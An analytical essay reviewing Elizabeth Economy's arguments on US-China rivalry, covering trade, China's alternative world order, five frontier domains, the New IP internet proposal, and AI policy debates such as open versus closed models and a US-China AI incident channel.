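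Economy wants the government to work more closely with American companies, which she says invest more than China does in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia without the United States getting any credit. (Investment figures normally leave out loans to governments, which paid for many of the ports and railways China built abroad, so the comparison makes the United States look better than it should.) She also wants developing countries to help write international rules, for example on AI, instead of receiving them from rich countries, and she thinks the United States needs a trade agenda. Hart agreed about trade when Economy asked her on the podcast what the administration should have done differently, calling trade deals with other countries "the missing piece of our toolkit".

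Hart's best example is Lithuania. In 2021 it let Taiwan open an office under its own name, and Beijing cut off trade. The United States offered $600 million in export financing to replace about $300 million in export credits that China had cancelled, and opened its military procurement to Lithuanian lasers. Lithuania also found new customers itself, and its laser exports to South Korea doubled. Other governments then asked for the same package. But only about 2 percent of Lithuania's GDP depended on China, and Hart recalls her boss saying that if they could not win this one, they had a problem. Most countries in Southeast Asia trade far more with China, so a few special purchases would not protect them. They would need lasting access to another large market, so I think trade is the most important item on Economy's list.

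It is also the least likely to happen. Trump left the main Pacific trade agreement in 2017, and Biden did not rejoin it because lowering tariffs was unpopular in both parties. Trump has moved further from what Economy and Hart wanted in his second term. In *America's Self-Defeating China Strategy*, Brainard (2025) wrote that Trump had broken with Biden's policy and seemed to have abandoned the strategic direction of his first term too. Brainard had been Biden's economic adviser, but Kardon also criticized the Trump administration, telling Economy in 2026 that its treatment of allies had damaged American credibility.

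People who want more restraint would object to the contest itself. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) does not discuss Economy's essay, but it begins with a crisis simulation in which Chinese players took American moves meant as restrained for preparations to fight. Economy describes a worldwide "battle" for influence, and Beijing might read a more complete American strategy as a plan to surround it. This is a real danger with warships and missiles, but it seems a weak objection to a trade deal with Indonesia, because Beijing is much less likely to mistake that for an attack.

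Ratner (2026), in *The Fault Lines in China's Power*, raises an objection from the other side that is harder to answer. He says that Beijing spent years working out where it could put pressure on the United States, while Washington was not ready to exploit what worries China's leaders. New mines and chip factories take years to build, and China can restrict another material well before they open. Its limits on rare earths, metals used in magnets and weapons, helped push Trump into a truce in October 2025. If Ratner is right, Economy's programme could leave the United States exposed to Chinese pressure until 2035, even if it works well by then.

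But American pressure on China has failed before. Foreign Affairs' *How America Can Stop Getting Played by China* (2026) recalls that in 1993 President Clinton tied China's trade status to progress on human rights. American companies warned that they would lose business, and Beijing largely ignored the conditions. Clinton dropped them the following year. Any new threat would need companies and allies willing to accept the losses from carrying it out, and they would have more reason to accept them if they could trade elsewhere.

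## Her account of China's global ambitions, technology and AI

Economy bases her advice to Washington on her view of what Xi wants from the rest of the world. She set out that view in her most recent book, *The World According to China*, which Polity published in 2021, according to her podcast biography, or 2022, according to her Hoover profile.

Economy calls Xi's goal a China-centric order, meaning an international system that has China at its centre and follows Chinese norms. According to Hoover's summary of the book, China would have realised its claims to Hong Kong, Taiwan and the South China Sea. It would have more political, economic and military reach abroad through the Belt and Road Initiative (BRI), Xi's programme of building and financing infrastructure in other countries. It would also have used its leading positions at the United Nations to align international norms, particularly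 on human rights, with its own.

Some of these goals are harder than others. Beijing already controls Hong Kong. Taking Taiwan would probably mean a war, but blocking a human rights resolution only takes enough votes. So China could achieve much of the order Economy describes without the part that worries Washington most.

### What other countries would get

In her *Foreign Affairs* essay *China's Alternative Order* (2024), Economy explains why other governments might want such a system. It would validate the political choices of non-democracies and give smaller democracies more say in how the world runs. Beijing makes this offer through four programmes. The BRI (2013) builds ports, railways and networks. The Global Development Initiative (2021) supports smaller projects in areas like health and poverty. The Global Security Initiative (2022) opposes alliances and holds that no state should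 make itself safer at another's expense, a principle that China and Russia have used to justify the invasion of Ukraine. Under the Global Civilization Initiative (2023), each state decides for itself what human rights mean.

Chinese officials sign up individual countries to China's programmes, tie the programmes to regional plans and write them into the UN's work. About 150 countries have joined the Belt and Road Initiative (BRI), and China has embedded it in more than two dozen UN agencies and programmes. The UN's economic and social affairs department, which a Chinese official had headed for over a decade, produced a report on how the BRI supports the UN's development goals. A trust fund that began with a $200 million Chinese pledge partly paid for the report.

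Economy explains well how Chinese phrases get into UN documents, but governments can endorse a phrase and then ignore it. She accepts that China has a mixed record of bringing about actual change. In February 2023, 141 countries voted to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine and only seven voted against. Her best evidence of a real effect is a UN Human Rights Council vote that stopped a debate on China's treatment of the Uyghurs. She says that 25 of the 31 emerging and middle-income members, not counting China, supported Beijing. Only 19 members in total voted against the debate, so her figure must include countries that abstained, though their abstentions were enough to give Beijing what it wanted.

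### Five frontiers

In October 2025, the *Istanbul Bridge* became the first major Chinese cargo ship to sail directly to Europe through the Arctic Ocean. It reached the British port of Felixstowe in 20 days, weeks faster than through the Suez Canal. In *How China Wins the Future*, Economy (2025) treats the voyage as a small sign of a much larger effort. The essay came out online that December and in the January/February 2026 issue of *Foreign Affairs*.

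She argues that Beijing is preparing to lead in five frontier domains: the deep seabed, the Arctic, space, cyberspace and the financial system. The seabed has lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt and manganese. The Arctic has perhaps 13 percent of the world's undiscovered oil and 30 percent of its undiscovered gas, and melting ice is opening new shipping routes there. Whoever leads in space and cyberspace will have military advantages and a large say in how the internet works, and the country that prints the world's reserve currency can borrow cheaply and cut its enemies off from payments. Economy thinks most analysts are watching the wrong things. She calls tariffs, chip restrictions and "short-term technological races" symptoms of the competition, while Beijing works on the underlying systems.

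She finds that China uses much the same method in every domain. It builds its own capability, joins the bodies that make the rules, founds new ones when it cannot win over the old ones, and keeps going after a failure.

Building the capability can take decades. China started research on deep-sea mining in the late 1970s, and now has at least 12 deep-sea research institutions and the world's largest fleet of civilian research ships. Soon after the Soviet Union and the United States launched satellites, Mao announced that China would make its own. China launched its first in 1970 and has launched more than 700 since, over a third of them for military purposes.

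The International Seabed Authority decides who may mine the ocean floor outside national waters. China has sat on its 36-member council almost continuously since 2001, gives it more money than any other country does, and has placed Chinese experts in important technical posts. Chinese firms hold five of its exploration contracts, the most of any country. China has no Arctic coast, but it became an observer at the Arctic Council in 2013. Chinese researchers now argue that climate change has made the region everybody's concern.

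China started its own bodies where existing ones were less useful. China and Russia plan a base at the moon's south pole, the International Lunar Research Station, as an alternative to NASA's Artemis programme. In 2015 China launched an alternative to SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. More than 1,700 banks are now connected to the Chinese system.

The history of China's currency, the renminbi, shows the persistence Economy describes. In 2009 Beijing began a trial that let some of its neighbours settle trade in renminbi, but it did not catch on. Beijing then added renminbi bonds, currency swaps with more than 30 countries and clearing banks in the main financial centres. By June 2025, China was settling almost 29 percent of its goods trade in its own currency.

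### New IP

New IP, a Chinese proposal for a new internet architecture, went through nearly all of these stages, so it is a useful test of the method. Computers on the internet exchange data under TCP/IP, a set of rules that American engineers designed in the 1970s. A message travels as small, addressed packets, which the network can pass along without knowing what they contain.

China had the capability to propose an alternative to TCP/IP, the internet's existing protocols. Its two big makers of telecommunications equipment, Huawei and ZTE, earn about 40 percent of the world's revenue in that business. In 2019 Huawei, two state-owned phone companies and China's industry ministry proposed the alternative, called New IP, to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. They argued that TCP/IP would not cope with future uses such as self-driving cars. Economy thinks they also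 had a political reason, because New IP would build state control into the network and make it easier for a central authority to shut parts of it down. The ITU was a convenient place to propose this because governments have the votes there, while engineers run the bodies that normally set internet standards.

Japan, the United States, European governments and leading internet engineers quickly objected that the existing rules could adapt and that New IP would split the internet into state-controlled networks. Europeans added that TCP/IP had not held back AI. China then sought support in poorer countries, where its Digital Silk Road programme was already offering equipment, finance and training. Ten African states backed the proposal, but there was little enthusiasm elsewhere.

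Economy reports that the analysts Henry Tugendhat and Julia Voo found no correlation between receiving Digital Silk Road help and supporting New IP. If cables and loans do not win countries' votes on standards, then building capability and changing the rules are less closely connected than her account suggests.

Huawei has since renamed New IP, and Chinese organisations take the same or similar proposals from one standards body to another. At a workshop in March 2025, Chinese participants pushed for a completely new core network for 6G, the next generation of mobile phone networks, which would also allow more control. Economy sees this as persistence, but it might only mean that few people want the idea, since a government that keeps trying looks persistent whether or not it is making progress. Better evidence for her view comes from several African countries where, according to experts she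 cites, Beijing has already introduced a routing system that gives governments more control over data traffic. Governments can buy such a system without waiting for an international standard.

### How far China has got

Economy concedes that the world has not fully accepted China's vision in any of the five domains. China wants 50 countries in the lunar station project. Eleven have joined besides China and Russia, and several of them have little or no space programme. By early November 2025, 60 countries had signed the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for exploring space. They included Senegal and Thailand, which had joined the Chinese project first. The comparison makes the American position look somewhat stronger than it is, because the accords are not binding and a country can sign them without building anything.

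In the Arctic, only 18 of 57 proposed Chinese investments were active, according to a 2025 Belfer Center study that Economy cites. Canada, Denmark, Iceland and Sweden had all rejected or cancelled projects. Even Russia, which has needed Chinese money since it invaded Ukraine, has not supported a bigger Chinese role in governing the region. At the International Seabed Authority (ISA), almost 40 members want a pause on seabed mining until there are environmental safeguards, while China wants to move faster.

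China's military reach has also grown slowly. It has opened no formal overseas base since Djibouti in 2017. Economy discussed this in her podcast interview with Isaac Kardon, whose Global Commons paper deals with China's security aims in the Indo-Pacific. In the Hoover Institution's account of the episode, Kardon says China opposes conflict in principle but does almost nothing to prevent it. That would make it a poor replacement for the alliances that the Global Security Initiative is meant to eliminate.

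The renminbi made up 2.9 percent of global payments in late 2025. Its share of the world's currency reserves had fallen to about 2.1 percent, from a peak of 2.8 percent in 2022. For the renminbi to be used much more widely, the Party would have to let money move more freely across the border and give up some of its control over the economy. Economy thinks Beijing has done better at weakening the dollar, and points out that the foreign-owned share of US Treasuries fell from 49 percent in 2008 to 30 percent in 2024. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States borrowed so much in those years that foreign holdings more than doubled in dollar terms.

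### Too weak or too clumsy?

Many American officials have concluded from such setbacks that China is too weak economically, or too clumsy diplomatically, to build the order Xi wants. Economy examined this view in 2024 and conceded much of it. China's economy was faltering, and many of its neighbours were moving closer to Washington. In a 2023 Pew survey of 24 countries, 28 percent of people had a favourable opinion of China, compared with nearly 60 percent for the United States. Italy had left the BRI, and Chinese financing for it had fallen sharply since 2016.

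She argues that China can gain support without being liked because so many countries are unhappy with the present order. They think the UN does not reflect how power is now distributed and that the United States ignores rules it helped to write. China also waits for opportunities. Its "Health Silk Road" attracted little attention in 2015, but Beijing revived it in 2020, when countries needed masks and doctors. She thinks Xi could seriously damage the existing order even if he never gets his own.

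She also cites an experiment with more than 6,000 people in 19 countries. At the start, 83 percent preferred the American political model to the Chinese one. After seeing Chinese government messages, alone or alongside American ones, participants preferred the Chinese models. However, they had to look at messages that most of them would otherwise never have seen. Opinion also shifts outside experiments. In a 2023 survey of Southeast Asian elites, majorities in seven of ten countries said they would side with the United States if they had to choose. A year later, China was narrowly ahead across the region in the same survey.

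The economic objection is stronger against the BRI than against the frontier domains. A poorer China would lend less, and its lending has dropped. But survey ships, committee seats and proposals to standards bodies cost far less than railways, so slow growth would not force Beijing to give them up. The moon base is an exception because it is expensive.

### Why she thinks Washington must compete

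Economy sees three options for the United States in the frontier domains: let China have what it wants, look for common ground, or compete. She rejects the first because it would harm American security and prosperity. She is more drawn to the second and thinks the two countries could do more science together in the deep sea and in space. But in most domains she finds their visions too far apart to reconcile, at least for now, which leaves competition.

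She wants the United States to compete through a long-term plan for each domain, with money for icebreakers, seabed mining technology, telecommunications and space. She credits Trump with starting some of this. She also wants Washington to win back its reputation as a responsible leader, using the Artemis Accords, which the first Trump administration created, as a model. The accords gave smaller countries clear rules, training in subjects like space law, and a chance to send astronauts to the moon with NASA.

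Her own evidence suggests that the United States need not compete equally hard everywhere. The Party's fear of losing control already holds the renminbi back, so in finance Washington could do a lot just by not giving other countries reasons to leave the dollar. The seabed is more urgent, but it is hard to see how Washington could defend the ISA without being a member. The United States never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so it has no vote on the mining rules. Economy does not discuss this problem in the essay, though she does warn that the Trump administration's threat to ignore the ISA's restrictions on mining would divide the United States from its allies and could start a race that China is better prepared to win.

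### AI

*How China Wins the Future* discusses AI only briefly, and Economy presumably counts it among the short-term races. That classification is questionable. A lead in AI models may last only months, but AI can speed up research in all five of her domains, and countries that build public services on Chinese models could find those models as hard to replace as Huawei's networks.

She has said more about AI on her podcast, *China Considered*, though mostly in questions to her guests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model, which others could run and adapt. It came close to OpenAI's best while apparently using far fewer chips, and Nvidia's share price plunged. That week Economy told Adam Segal, who directs digital policy at CFR, that AI was one more technology "where China is going to demonstrate its prowess", after electric cars and clean energy. In the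 Hoover Institution's transcript (2025), she traces this prowess to the Made in China 2025 plan. AI was not one of the plan's ten headline industries, and Beijing gave it a separate national plan in 2017. But her broader point holds, since in both cases the state chose a technology early and backed it for years.

Segal thought it was too early to say that chip controls had failed, because DeepSeek's founder kept naming access to chips as his biggest problem. Economy asked whether US policy should change but did not give her own answer. In her 2024 essay, however, she wrote that defensive policies are often necessary but "grant only short-term protections", so the United States also has to invest in research and attract talented immigrants.

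Economy came closest to a position on open-weight models in July 2025, when her guest was Amy Zegart, a Hoover specialist on technology and national security. Zegart said she had favoured protecting American models until DeepSeek changed her mind. She now thought that AI would spread whatever companies did, and that keeping models closed was a failing strategy. Economy pushed back, asking whether it wasn't fine for Meta to share its models while other companies kept theirs closed, and whether Americans should not be "a little protective of our IP" (Hoover Institution transcript, 2025). She added that the United States had often been too willing to share technology, and that China had sometimes just taken it.

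Zegart had also studied the 223 people who contributed to DeepSeek's papers. More than half of the researchers her team could trace had never trained outside China. This weakens the case for relying on secrecy, because China can produce top AI researchers without American universities. Economy agreed that the United States would have to work harder to attract foreign talent and train its own. She also thought it would be a problem if private companies had to replace most of the government's funding for basic research.

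The choice between open and closed models had become harder by the summer of 2026. According to *Open or Closed*, from the National Committee on US-China Relations, the US government put Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls on 12 June. It later lifted the controls, but foreign customers now have to consider that Washington might cut off their access to a closed American model. At almost the same time, the Chinese firms Z.ai and Moonshot released very capable open models that anyone could download. Economy's instinct to protect American technology may therefore conflict with her wish for other countries to build on it.

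She returned to the subject that October, when she hosted Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who has also written a paper on AI and China for the Global Commons project. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Chorzempa distinguishes three races: to build the most capable models, to get them into use at home, and to get them into use abroad. He doubts that China is as far ahead in adoption as many people assume. The race abroad is close to Economy's own subject because it concerns whose technology other countries come to depend on. These are Chorzempa's arguments, however, and Economy may not share them. She also discussed AI with Ian Bremmer that month in GZERO Media's *The great US-China superpower rivalry, with Elizabeth Economy* (2026).

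Economy and Chorzempa also discussed the new AI dialogue between the two governments, which Trump and Xi launched at the White House on 24 September, as ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) records. Neither of her two essays proposes AI talks with China. But when Segal said the Biden administration should have started talking to Beijing about cyber issues sooner, Economy agreed that the administration had spent nearly three years competing before it began to manage the competition. In 2024 she also advised Washington to look for new areas of cooperation.

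Economy has written little about AI safety. In her 2024 essay, she calls for international norms, and perhaps new institutions, to increase AI's benefits and limit its harms, but she does not specify the harms. Zegart raised the danger that nobody can recall an unsafe open model after its release, and Economy did not pursue it. The two governments have since taken up a narrower problem. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), a November event, covered their plans for an emergency channel for AI incidents. Such a channel would not require them to agree about the future of the internet or the dollar, so it could work even if Economy is right that their visions are too far apart.
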